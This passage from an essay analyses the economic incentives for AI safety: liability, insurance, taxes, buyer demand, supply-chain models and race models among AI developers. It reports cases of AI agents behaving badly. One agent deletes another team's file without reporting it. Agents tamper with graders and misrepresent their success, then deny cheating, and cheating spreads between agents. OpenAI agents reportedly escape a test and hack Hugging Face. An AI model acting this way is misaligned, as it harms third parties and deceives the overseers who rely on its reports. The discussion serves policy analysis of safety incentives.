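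Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think liability should mostly fill gaps until regulators have proper rules. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability deals directly with the main problem, harm that developers don't pay for. Weil's case is strong for accidents costing millions or billions. For a catastrophe that could kill everyone, the limit of 80,000 supports the first view.

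### When insurance reduces risk

Compulsory insurance would make developers pay for some of the harm in advance. Few would buy enough cover voluntarily. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 in assets who insured against a $100,000 liability would spend seven-tenths of the premium on covering losses they would never have had to bear.

Insurance can make a firm more careful if the insurer can check what precautions the firm takes. If the firm with $30 million of assets must insure against the full $100 million, a fair premium is $10 million without the precaution and $5 million with it. When the insurer can check, the firm spends $2 million on the precaution to save $5 million. When the insurer can't check, the premium is the same either way, so the firm has no financial reason to take the precaution. An uninsured firm would have a stronger incentive, because the precaution would reduce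 its own expected loss by $1.5 million.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, reaches the same conclusion about compulsory insurance, and warns that such requirements can also shut out firms with few assets. Losing those firms is not always bad. Trout cites a study by the economist Judson Boomhower of a requirement that Texas oil and gas producers post financial guarantees. Some small firms left the industry, many of them with poor environmental records, and pollution fell.

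Besides adjusting premiums, insurers can use audits, safety conditions, deductibles and research, according to Trout, who notes that American car insurers jointly fund an institute that rates how well cars protect people in crashes. Insurers can also correct optimism, since a founder who dismisses a danger still has to pay a premium that someone else set. But Trout also cites insurers that charged too little to win customers, or helped clients avoid liability through box-ticking and hiding information.

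Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, concludes that a broad insurance requirement would do little good for frontier AI. Trout instead recommends a narrow requirement covering catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, with a single specialised insurer for the few largest developers. Ideally this would be a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, so that each developer would help pay for the others' accidents and have a reason to check on them. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer it wholly controlled. Weil now favours insurance too. Harvard (2026) announced a February talk by Weil on combining strict liability and punitive damages with insurance cover that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities.

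An insurer can check whether a developer guards its model's weights or runs the tests it promised, but not yet whether a very capable model would act against its users. It also has no record of past AI catastrophes to base a price on. And like the developer, it is judgment-proof, because it can lose no more than its own capital. An insurer that has promised to pay up to $50 billion therefore ignores most of an $80,000 trillion loss. So insurance suits disasters that cost billions of dollars much better than the loss of human control.

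### A tax on expected harm

A tax can avoid the judgment-proof problem because the developer pays before anything goes wrong. The idea goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed in 1920 that governments tax activities that harm others. If the tax is $p(z)(D-A)$, the expected harm to everyone else, the developer minimises

$$z + p(z)\,A + p(z)\,(D-A) = z + p(z)\,D,$$

which is society's problem exactly. Each safety improvement lowers the tax bill by as much as it benefits other people.

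The government has to know $p(z)$ to set the tax, and a small error in $p(z)$ changes the tax by a large amount. If the harm from a catastrophe is valued at $80,000 trillion, a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe each month means a tax of $80 billion a month. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $5.7 billion a month, which would cover the tax only if the monthly risk were below one in 14 million. Nobody can measure a risk that small. At the much larger risks in Gan's model, the tax amounts to a ban. If the developer and the government disagree about the danger, even a carefully calculated tax can lead to the wrong release decision.

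A tax on AI chips, which Jones suggested as a way to fund safety research, is easier to collect. It discourages large training runs, but careful and reckless developers pay the same tax per chip, so the tax alone gives neither a reason to use its chips more carefully.

A tax on harm alone can also stop projects that are worth doing. Suppose an AI system would bring $100 billion of benefits, impose $60 billion of expected harm on other people and earn its developer $40 billion after costs. Society would gain, but a developer that had to pay the full $60 billion would cancel the project. Besides taxing the harm, the government would need to reward the developer for the benefits that customers and the public receive.

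## Whether customers pay for safety

Customers might give developers some of the incentive to make AI safer that damages, insurance and taxes do not. A business that buys an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, wants it to follow instructions, protect confidential files and report when it has failed. A developer can charge more for an agent that does these things reliably, as it can for any other improvement. But the business gains almost nothing from safeguards that stop a stranger from using the AI to make a nerve agent, and it may dislike them if they also block harmless questions about chemistry.

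Many safety improvements protect both the buyer and other people. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in one task out of a thousand, and each mistake costs the buyer $500 and other people $2,000. Halving the rate saves the buyer 25 cents a task and other people a dollar. If the improvement costs 50 cents a task, society would gain a net 75 cents a task, but a buyer who considers only its own losses won't pay for it.

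Whether customers pay for a safer agent depends on who bears the loss, not on what the agent did. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of the tests behind the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. An agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and filed no report. A company that employed both teams would pay to prevent such losses, but if the teams worked for different companies, the buyer of the agent could ignore much of the damage.

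Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated on their own task, compared with 2 percent of the others. A company that brings an unreliable agent to a joint project may therefore make its partners' agents less reliable too, and the agent's price doesn't reflect that harm.

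### When buyers cannot see the difference

Even when customers want safety, a market can fail to supply it if they can't tell which products are safe. George Akerlof described this problem in 1970 using second-hand cars. Suppose a safe AI model is worth $100 a month to a customer and costs $85 to supply, while an unsafe one is worth $60 and costs $50. Half the models on sale are safe, but they all look alike, so customers pay at most the average value of $80. That doesn't cover the cost of a safe model, so its developer withdraws it or stops spending on safety. Customers then expect an unsafe model and pay no more than $60. The unsafe model creates $10 a month of value above its cost, $5 less than the safe one would have.

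Customers learn about frequent, visible failures from experience. A business that runs 10,000 tasks a month would soon notice an agent that ruins one task in a hundred, but it could use an agent for years without learning whether the chance of a disaster was one in ten million or one in a billion.

Agents may also conceal ordinary failures. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 percent of them. One agent said it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one it failed to convert.

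Customers can't rely on an agent to report its own cheating. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* describes cybersecurity tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), in which all five models took forbidden shortcuts. When testers later asked the models whether they had cheated, the models admitted it less than half the time. AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases.

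Developers publish model cards, which describe a new model's abilities and test results. But *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, notes that the cards have no common format and are written mainly for AI specialists. A business can hardly use them to compare two products, so it may buy a riskier one than it wants or buy nothing.

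### Who invests in a supply chain

Many customers use a product that another company has built on a developer's model, and either the developer or that company can make the product safer. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, asks which of them will. The paper's example is competing travel agencies whose chatbots may give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

The developer first decides how much safety training to give its model, then bargains with each agency over a fee. Each agency decides how much training to add, and finally the agencies compete for customers. An agency's cost per sale, before it pays for access to the model, is

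$$c = a + \frac{b}{(k + n^{\rho})^{\beta}}.$$

Here $a$ is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and $b$ sets the cost of accidents. The agency collects $k$ examples for safety training, and the developer collects $n$. A model without extra training has $n = 1$. The exponent $\rho$ is between 0 and 1 because the developer's general examples help the agency less than examples about bookings. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly accidents fall as examples are added.

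Each agency adds examples until the last one costs as much as it saves. It therefore aims at a fixed total, $k_m$, and supplies whatever the developer has not:

$$k = \max(0,\; k_m - n^{\rho}).$$

As long as the agencies are still adding examples, extra training by the developer saves them money but doesn't make the chatbots any safer. Total safety rises only once the developer alone exceeds $k_m$, and the agencies then add nothing. The developer is more likely to exceed $k_m$ when it has many customers, because it trains the model once and can collect a fee from each.

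Suppose $k_m = 100$, $\rho = 1/2$, $\beta = 1$ and each example costs $1. The developer charges a flat subscription and captures half of what its training saves the agencies. With 40 agencies, it collects 100 examples, which are worth $\sqrt{100} = 10$ to each agency, and each agency adds 90. Collecting 400 examples would cost the developer another $300 and save the agencies another $400, but the developer would receive only $200 of that, so it stops at 100. With 800 agencies of the same size, it would collect about 15,900 examples, worth 126 to each agency, and the agencies would add none.

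Tsoy finds that the developer invests less in safety if it charges by the token, as developers often do. A fee per token raises an agency's cost for each sale, which hurts the agency by more than the developer gains. Competition generally leads the agencies themselves to invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and wins sales from its rivals. They may still invest too little for the public, because profit leaves out any harm to travellers that the agencies don't pay for.

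In the model, the agencies bear all the costs of accidents. In an extension, Tsoy finds that moving part of their liability to the developer changes only the fees, because the developer passes the cost back to the agencies. Adding new liability increases investment if training can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise it may reduce investment by making the business less profitable.

The first of these findings seems to depend on agencies being able to pay their damages. If a large claim would bankrupt a small agency, moving the liability to a richer developer would increase what the two companies together expect to pay. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and considers only errors that more training data gradually reduces.

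### How a weak standard can backfire

A minimum safety standard never reduces total safety in Tsoy's model unless it is so strict that companies give up on AI. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, reach a less reassuring result. Their basic model has one developer and one specialist, a company that adapts the AI to a particular use. They agree on how to share the revenue, then the developer raises safety to $\beta_0$ and the specialist raises it further to $\beta_1$. In the simplest case, revenue equals $\beta_1$. If they share it equally, their profits are

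$$U_{\text{dev}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\beta_1 - \beta_0^2, \qquad U_{\text{spec}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\beta_1 - (\beta_1 - \beta_0)^2.$$

Without regulation, each company contributes 0.25 and safety reaches 0.5. Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.4, a level it already exceeds. The developer can then contribute nothing and rely on the law to make the specialist reach 0.4 alone. Doing so loses the developer 0.05 of revenue but saves it 0.0625 of cost, so it stops contributing and safety falls to 0.4.

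| Minimum standard | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 for the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 for the specialist | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With equal shares, a standard that applies only to the specialist lowers safety if it is set between 0.375 and 0.5. Below 0.375, the developer doesn't change its behavior, because doing so would lose more revenue than it saved. Above 0.5, the standard raises safety, but the specialist makes no profit. Above 2, neither company can make the product profitable, so nobody builds it.

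Both companies do better in the last row of the table than with no regulation, but a promise alone could not get them there. Once the developer had contributed 0.5, the specialist would earn more by stopping at 0.75 than by continuing to 1. The developer foresees this and contributes less. A standard that applies to both companies makes the promise credible, which may be one reason some firms ask for regulation.

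Laufer and colleagues prove that, in their basic model, some weak standard for the specialist backfires whenever both companies receive part of the revenue. Tsoy's result differs mainly because the second company reacts differently. Tsoy's agencies make up for a careless developer even without a law, so a weak standard gives the developer no new reason to cut back. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the specialist adds the same 0.25 to whatever it receives unless the law demands more.

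A bank with its own testing team may resemble Tsoy's agencies, while a start-up that adds a little software to someone else's model may resemble the specialist. A regulator that doesn't know which case it faces should not rely only on rules for the final product. In the example, requiring the developer to contribute at least 0.25 would prevent the fall in safety.

### Four kinds of buyer

CNAS divides demand for AI into four markets: businesses, consumers, governments and developers' internal use. It bases its judgments on desk research and dozens of interviews, not on measurements of what buyers pay.

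Businesses tend to be cautious about AI because they have to satisfy regulators and protect their reputations, and their IT departments can watch for strange behaviour. CNAS thinks that developers might therefore compete to show that their models are reliable, especially since industry insiders expect businesses to become the largest source of revenue. But caution can also keep businesses from adopting AI. In Census Bureau surveys that CNAS cites, only 18 percent of American businesses used AI for any function.

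Consumers demand less safety. Someone may worry that a chatbot will leak their messages but give little thought to whether it makes cyberattacks on other people easier. Consumer products also earn money from attention and advertising, which rewards developers for keeping people engaged. CNAS points out that users of other online products have cared little about how companies process their data or about the terms and conditions. It still recommends that developers be more transparent, so that customers and investors who want safer AI can influence them.

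Governments have the strongest reasons to care about disasters, because they are responsible for the whole population's safety. They can write safety requirements into their contracts, which other buyers may then adopt. But a government may want a model with fewer safeguards for its army or police. CNAS gives the contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon as an example.

When a developer uses a model only internally, no outside customer can demand that it be safe. CNAS warns that developers may spend less on safeguards for a model they don't plan to release, although keeping it internal also keeps it away from criminals. Outsiders can still be harmed. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та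 Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

### What public tests show

Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios to measure how often agents cheat, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. InternetUA reports 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 and 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7, and says open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot also ranked near the bottom.

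Customers who knew and cared about these rates would probably buy the worst models only if those models were much cheaper or cheating did little harm in their work. Customers might also buy them because they can't tell how safe each model is. Most public safety data had come from developers' own tests, and Gray Swan wants its tracker to help businesses judge the risks for themselves.

The tracker also covers safety that mainly protects people other than the customer. It estimates the chance that a single attempt to bypass a model's safeguards will yield help with chemical or biological weapons.

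| Model | Cheating on tasks | Chemical safeguards fail | Biological safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If developers responded only to customers, they would reduce cheating and neglect the weapons safeguards. Among these three models from two companies, the one that cheats least also has the strongest safeguards. The sample is too small to refute the theory, and OpenAI may have strengthened its safeguards because it feared lawsuits or new laws, or because it wanted to prevent attacks.

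The two kinds of safety may also share a cause. InternetUA mentions research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, also relays a warning about higher-stakes settings. If this is right, businesses that pay for honest agents also give everyone else some protection. The benefit would be smaller if developers trained models only to avoid the kinds of cheating that customers notice.

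None of this evidence shows that safer models sell better or at higher prices. Gray Swan's tracker doesn't record sales or prices, and both supply-chain models assume that safety pays without testing it. Any price premium could also be modest. If an agent misrepresents its success in 2 percent of sessions, as in Zhang's data, and each case costs $50 to find and repair, an agent that never misrepresented its success would be worth only $1 more per session.

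Tracking which models businesses use after 1 December 2026, when the tracker made the differences in cheating public, would be more informative than comparing the sales of safe and unsafe models. OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places for avoiding cheating, but they also make some of the most capable models, so customers may be choosing them for either reason. If businesses had wanted honest agents but could not identify them, they should start to leave the models that cheat most for others of similar ability and price. If they stay, they either distrust the scores or don't care enough about cheating to switch.

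## The race to be first

A developer that expects AGI to be worth far more than its current sales has less reason to care what today's customers want. It cares most about building AGI before its rivals do, and if safety work slows it down, it could lose the whole prize.

### Trading safety for a better chance of winning

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of this choice, $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability $c$ between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, $c - s$, wins. Its AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$. A team with capability 1.5 and safety 0.9 scores 0.6, so it loses to a less capable team with capability 1 and safety 0.3, which scores 0.7. This raises the chance of disaster from 10 percent to 70 percent.

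A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, $1 - e$ if a rival wins and the rival's AI works, and 0 after any disaster. The number $e$, called enmity, runs from 0 for teams that don't care who wins to 1 for teams that consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows any capability, even its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability $1/n$. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount $\epsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\epsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $se$. But the cut also costs it $\epsilon$ whenever it wins, which happens $1/n$ of the time. The gain and the cost balance when

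$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

or at full safety if this exceeds 1. Extra teams make everyone less careful because a team that will probably lose anyway rarely suffers from its own recklessness. A higher $\mu$ makes everyone more careful, since differences in skill then matter more than anything a team can gain by cutting corners.

If every team knows every capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead $\Delta$ over the runner-up. The runner-up could overtake it only by choosing a safety level below $s - \Delta$. That isn't worth doing if losing pays at least as much, so the leader can safely choose any $s$ for which

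$$(1-e)s \ge s - \Delta, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

If two developers have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2 and their enmity is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. Halving the enmity doubles the leader's safety level to 0.6 and reduces the chance of disaster to 40 percent.

In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability and chooses $s = c/(en - e + 1)$, so weaker teams take more risk than stronger ones. The table gives the average risk of disaster for an enmity of 1 and $\mu = 2$.

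| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams makes the race closer. With $n$ teams, the average gap between the best two is $\mu/(n+1)$. When $\mu = 2$, that is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. More knowledge raises the risk because a team that learns it is in a close race has a reason to gamble.

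Both patterns have exceptions. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and $\mu = 0.5$, the risks are 50, 78 and 67 percent, so the danger is greatest when teams know only their own capability. With that same information and enmity, but with skill mattering a great deal ($\mu = 5$), five teams are safer than two, at 1.3 percent against 3.0 percent, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others.

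Armstrong and colleagues thought the case with no knowledge was close to the AI research of their day, when nobody knew how hard the problem was. Developers now publish benchmark scores for every major model, so they are nearer to the last row. Even so, secrecy would not necessarily make them safer. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites later work in which revealing capabilities usually reduces risk, and rivals that want to restrain each other over time need to see what the others are doing.

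### Racing towards a loss

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, no team can end up with less than zero, so it always makes sense to take part. The puzzle is why a firm would race when it expects to lose by winning. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, a disaster would cost every firm 90, and the probability of disaster is 60 percent. A firm's expected payoffs are

$$\text{it wins: } 0.4 \times 100 - 0.6 \times 90 = -14, \qquad \text{a rival wins: } -0.6 \times 90 = -54.$$

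A firm with no rivals would not build AGI. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, winning the race leaves the firm 40 better off than losing it. When two equal firms race, each has an expected loss of 34, though both would lose nothing if neither built AGI. If the cost of a disaster rises to 900, the winner's payoff becomes −500 and the loser's −540, so the gain from winning is still 40.

David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* turns this into a general result. Tan has two states in mind, but the argument is the same for firms. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the AI is safe, $D$ the cost of disaster to each player and $I$ the cost of deploying. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the smallest prize for which a player deploys is

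$$\frac{I}{\pi} \ \text{in a race}, \qquad \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi} \ \text{alone}, \qquad \frac{I + 2(1-\pi)D}{\pi} \ \text{if it counts both players' losses}.$$

If deploying costs nothing in the example, these threshold prizes are 0, 135 and 270. Tan calls the range between the first two the "suicide region". A worse disaster widens this region, because $D$ raises the second threshold but does not appear in the first. For the same reason, Tan expects a limited AI disaster to do little to slow the race unless it leads governments to change the payoffs.

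A worse disaster can speed up the race if each firm thinks itself more careful than its rival, because each then has more reason to win. Suppose a firm puts the risk of disaster at 60 percent if it wins and 70 percent if its rival does. The rival's victory is then worth −63 to the firm, so the gain from winning rises from 40 to 49. If the loss from a disaster were 900 instead of 90, the gain would be 130.

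This all assumes that the rival goes ahead regardless. Let $q$ be the probability that the rival builds AGI if the firm holds back. Holding back is then worth $-54q$, which is better than the −34 from racing if $q$ is below 63 percent. At a disaster cost of 900, that threshold rises to 96 percent. The size of the disaster therefore matters if the firm's restraint might stop the rival. Tan notes that a model from RAND becomes an assurance game if the cost of losing control exceeds the advantage of being first, but replies that this describes the time before a race begins, while the new model starts with the race under way. That seems a fair account of the difference, but it assumes that a racer won't stop.

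Tan would require a player to deposit capital before deploying a system and forfeit it if the system is uncertified. The rival doesn't lose this deposit, so the threat of forfeiture affects the player's decision even though the shared disaster doesn't. In the example, forfeiting a deposit of more than 40 would make winning worse than losing.

### The critical number of firms

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which improves their chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share of it goes to speed. All firms race if there are more than a critical number of them, even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off.

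A simpler race with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Keep the prize of 100 and the disaster cost of 90, and let the probability of disaster equal the share $x$ of its resources that the winner put into speed. Let $V$ be what a firm expects from being in the race. Reaching AGI today would be worth $100(1-x) - 90x$, or $100 - 190x$. A little more speed gives the firm a better chance of collecting this sum instead of $V$. It also makes any victory more likely to end in disaster, which would cost the firm 190: the lost prize plus the damage. The firm adds speed until

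$$(100 - 190x) - V = 190x, \qquad x = \frac{100 - V}{380}.$$

A firm that expects more from the race therefore takes fewer risks. When one of $n$ equal firms reaches AGI, the average payoff is

$$\frac{100(1-x)}{n} - 90x,$$

and $V$ is this amount, discounted for the wait. An extra firm leaves each with a smaller chance of the prize and the same exposure to disaster. So $V$ falls and $x$ rises. With three firms $V$ is slightly above zero, and with four it is negative.

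Extra resources bring AGI sooner, which moves $V$ further from zero. If $V$ is positive, it rises, and firms spend more on safety to protect a valuable future. If $V$ is negative, it falls because the expected loss is closer, so firms have less to preserve and put more into speed. The table assumes that investors want a return of 20 percent a year and that a small firm would take five years on average to reach AGI if it put everything into speed. A large firm has four times the resources.

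| Share put into speed, which is also the risk of disaster | Small firms | Large firms |
|---|---|---|
| Two firms | 25.0% | 23.3% |
| Five firms | 28.0% | 29.0% |

Breaking up the two large firms into eight small ones would keep total resources the same but raise the risk from 23.3 to 29.6 percent. Each of the five small firms expects to lose about 6 by racing, but it would lose more, about 13, if it quit and the others carried on.

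Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but that they lower risk when there are fewer firms than the critical number and raise it when there are more. A limit on computing could therefore make a race between two firms more dangerous and a race between ten safer. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain. The three researchers also see merit in a public project that puts safety before speed, since it could make private firms more careful.

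A regulator would find it hard to tell whether an industry has more firms than the critical number, because nobody can measure the prize or the cost of a disaster. In the simple race above, the critical number is 2 plus the ratio of the prize to that cost, or about 3.1. If a disaster cost each firm only 20, it would be 7. The five American developers that signed the White House accord would be above the first number but below the second.

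The model offers an explanation for why executives warn about AI while spending billions to build it. Above the critical number, a firm would welcome a rule that slowed every firm, but it gains nothing by dropping out alone. Bueno de Mesquita points out that such a firm may ask for regulation out of self-interest.

### Why two rivals might be the worst case

Polborn, one of the three, had reached a different conclusion about numbers a year earlier in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). The paper begins with the Manhattan Project, where some physicists feared in 1942 that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, said he would not go ahead if the chance was more than about three in a million. Polborn's model shows how much more risk competing developers might accept.

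Each of $N$ players decides how powerful and unrestricted to make its technology. Stronger technology is more likely to win the contest, but if anyone's exceeds an unknown limit, everybody dies. Let $v$ be the value of winning relative to the harm of a catastrophe, and let $\alpha$ measure how decisive a small advantage is. If risk rises in proportion to strength, the probability of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is

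$$P = \left[1 + \frac{N^2}{N-1}\cdot\frac{1 + v/N}{\alpha v}\right]^{-1}.$$

Suppose winning is worth a tenth of the harm, so $v = 0.1$. At $\alpha = 30$, a player whose technology is 1 percent stronger than its only rival's wins 57 percent of the time. Two players then accept a 42 percent chance of catastrophe, and five accept 32 percent. At $\alpha = 3$, where the same advantage hardly matters, two players accept about 7 percent and five accept about 4 percent.

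All players choose the same strength of technology, even if some care much less about winning, and the player who most wants to win determines the risk for everyone. Because the danger depends only on the strongest technology, a player who chose a weaker one would reduce its own chance of winning without making anyone safer.

Extra rivals reduce the danger in Polborn's model because a small advantage is less likely to beat four opponents than one, while a player still loses as much from its own death. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a team suffers from its own recklessness only if it wins. The models' results differ largely because in Polborn's a losing developer's AI can also cause the disaster. Polborn's assumption seems more realistic, since OpenAI's agents were able to hack Hugging Face without OpenAI first winning a race.

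But Polborn also assumes that the same unknown limit applies to every system, so a second system of equal strength adds no danger. If each developer instead had an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 10 percent with two developers and 23 percent with five, which would be a strong reason to want fewer developers.

### Changing the price of compute

A government, or a chip supplier with enough market power, could alter the race by changing what compute costs. In Jensen and colleagues' model, each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety:

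$$p = B X_p^{\beta}, \qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha}\, p^{-\theta}.$$

$X_p$ and $X_s$ are the amounts of compute used for performance and safety, and $A$ and $B$ measure how productive that compute is. A developer's chance of winning is its performance $p$ divided by the total performance of all developers. $s$ is the odds that its AI causes no disaster, so $s = 3$ means odds of 3 to 1, or a 75 percent chance. The exponent $\theta$ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves.

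Suppose dearer compute leads a developer to buy half as much for each purpose. This multiplies the odds of safety by $(1/2)^{\alpha - \theta\beta}$, which is an improvement only if

$$\theta > \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5, a 50 percent chance of a safe outcome rises to 59 percent at $\theta = 2$ and falls to 46 percent at $\theta = 0.5$. Jensen and colleagues find the same threshold when identical developers can also change how they divide their compute. If $\theta$ is low, the tax on AI chips that Charles Jones suggested could therefore make the race itself more dangerous, even if the tax funded useful safety research.

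Nobody has measured $\theta$ for the risk of losing control of an AI. Jensen and colleagues mention a 2022 finding that, as language models grew, they became helpful and harmless at similar rates. This is weak evidence about much stronger systems, because training a chatbot to behave well in conversation differs from keeping control of an AI more capable than its developers.

A large enough subsidy for a single developer pushes the risk towards zero, because that developer can win easily even while being careful. A small one may increase the risk by making the developer compete harder. The result for large subsidies assumes that the developer values performance only as a way to win. A developer that wanted a more powerful AI for its own sake would not put all its spare chips into safety.

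Subsidising the more careful developer can make the race less safe, because the less careful one may respond by cutting corners, and the favoured developer's extra safety may not make up for it. In that case, subsidising the less careful developer can work better, since it no longer has to hurry and its cautious rival doesn't react as strongly. The careful developer is the better one to subsidise if it believes safety is far harder than its rival does and only the winner can cause a disaster. Jensen and colleagues found these results by solving the model for many combinations of numbers, and do not claim to have proved them in general.

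### Sharing the prize

The gain from winning also shrinks if the winner has to share. Suppose the winner in the example with a prize of 100 must give half to the loser. Each firm then expects a payoff of −34 whether it wins or loses, so neither has a reason to be first, and neither would build AGI.

A windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, works through donations instead. Firms promise in advance to give much of any extremely large profit from AI to good causes. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add such a promise to Armstrong and colleagues' race. The winner gives away a share $\tau$ of the prize. Every firm, including the losers, values a donated dollar at $1 - w$ of a dollar it keeps. The clause lowers the enmity that drives the race from $e$ to

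$$e\,\frac{1-\tau}{1-\tau w}.$$

In the main example, two firms know each other's capabilities, $\mu$ is 2 and $e$ is 0.5. Without a clause, the risk of disaster is 23 percent and each firm's expected payoff is 0.578, where 1 is the value of winning safely and keeping everything. If the winner gives everything away, neither firm cares who wins, so the risk disappears and each firm gets $1 - w$. Both firms should therefore sign if they value a donated dollar at 58 cents or more.

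A clause that gives away only part of the prize can appeal less to firms than one that gives away all of it, because the partial donation costs the winner money and still leaves enough rivalry to endanger the prize. If the firms value a donated dollar at 60 cents, a promise to give away half lowers the risk to 15 percent but also lowers each firm's payoff slightly, to 0.575. A promise to give away everything raises the payoff to 0.60.

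A developer that knows it is ahead may still want to sign. Suppose competition forces a leader down to a safety level of 0.5. At the same 60 cents, giving away 62.5 percent of the prize would let it choose full safety and raise its expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.75. Only a leader so far ahead that it already chooses full safety has nothing to gain. Bova and colleagues generally find that firms are more willing to join when the race is more dangerous.

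To stop firms from waiting for others to sign, the clause could take effect only once every competitor has joined. A harder problem is that the winner of such a race might become powerful enough to ignore its promise. The clause also shares only money, and some developers may mainly want control. Trout argues that the people in charge believe the winner will decide humanity's future. If so, a firm might still race even if it had to give up all its profit.

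### When safety work also improves the product

In most of these models, only one developer wins, and each developer chooses its level of caution only once. Both simplifications probably exaggerate the pressure to race. Several developers have stayed near the frontier for years, so a loser may still earn a lot. A developer that sees a rival slow down can also slow down in response. Unlike a later model by Gan, none of these models separates the incentive to win the prize from ordinary impatience and indifference to other people's losses.

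These models also mostly assume that safety slows teams down, and the results change a great deal when it doesn't. Suppose safety also makes the AI more useful, which offsets half of the slowdown, so that a safety level of $s$ lowers a team's score by only $s/2$. In Armstrong and colleagues' race with five teams and an enmity of 1, the risk then falls from 60 to 20 percent if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and from 67 to 45 percent if they all know every team's capability. If safety didn't slow teams down at all, every team would choose full safety, regardless of the number of teams or the enmity between them.

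In Jensen and colleagues' model, the same idea corresponds to a low or negative $\theta$. Their example is self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe. Making compute more expensive would then be a mistake, because it would reduce both performance and safety.

These more favorable results apply only if the safety work that helps a developer win also prevents the disaster. Suppose a developer trains its agents to report failures honestly, which customers want, and separately tests whether a new model could escape the developer's control. Competition encourages the training, but the tests still take time and chips. If the tests are what prevents a disaster, the risk in the five-team race goes back to 60 percent or more.

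Trout similarly expects fierce competition to make developers invest heavily in preventing many kinds of accident, because safety spending is hard to separate from spending on quality. But Trout thinks they neglect research on rare catastrophes, and cites a growing number of reports that leading firms have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities.

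## How much of the speed comes from rivalry

A developer may hurry because it wants to beat its rivals, because its investors want profits soon, or because others would bear much of the damage from a disaster. The distinction matters for policy, since making victory less valuable doesn't reduce impatience. Gan has made the main attempt to separate and quantify these motives, by having three developers compete in the takeoff model described earlier.

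### The payoff and the contest

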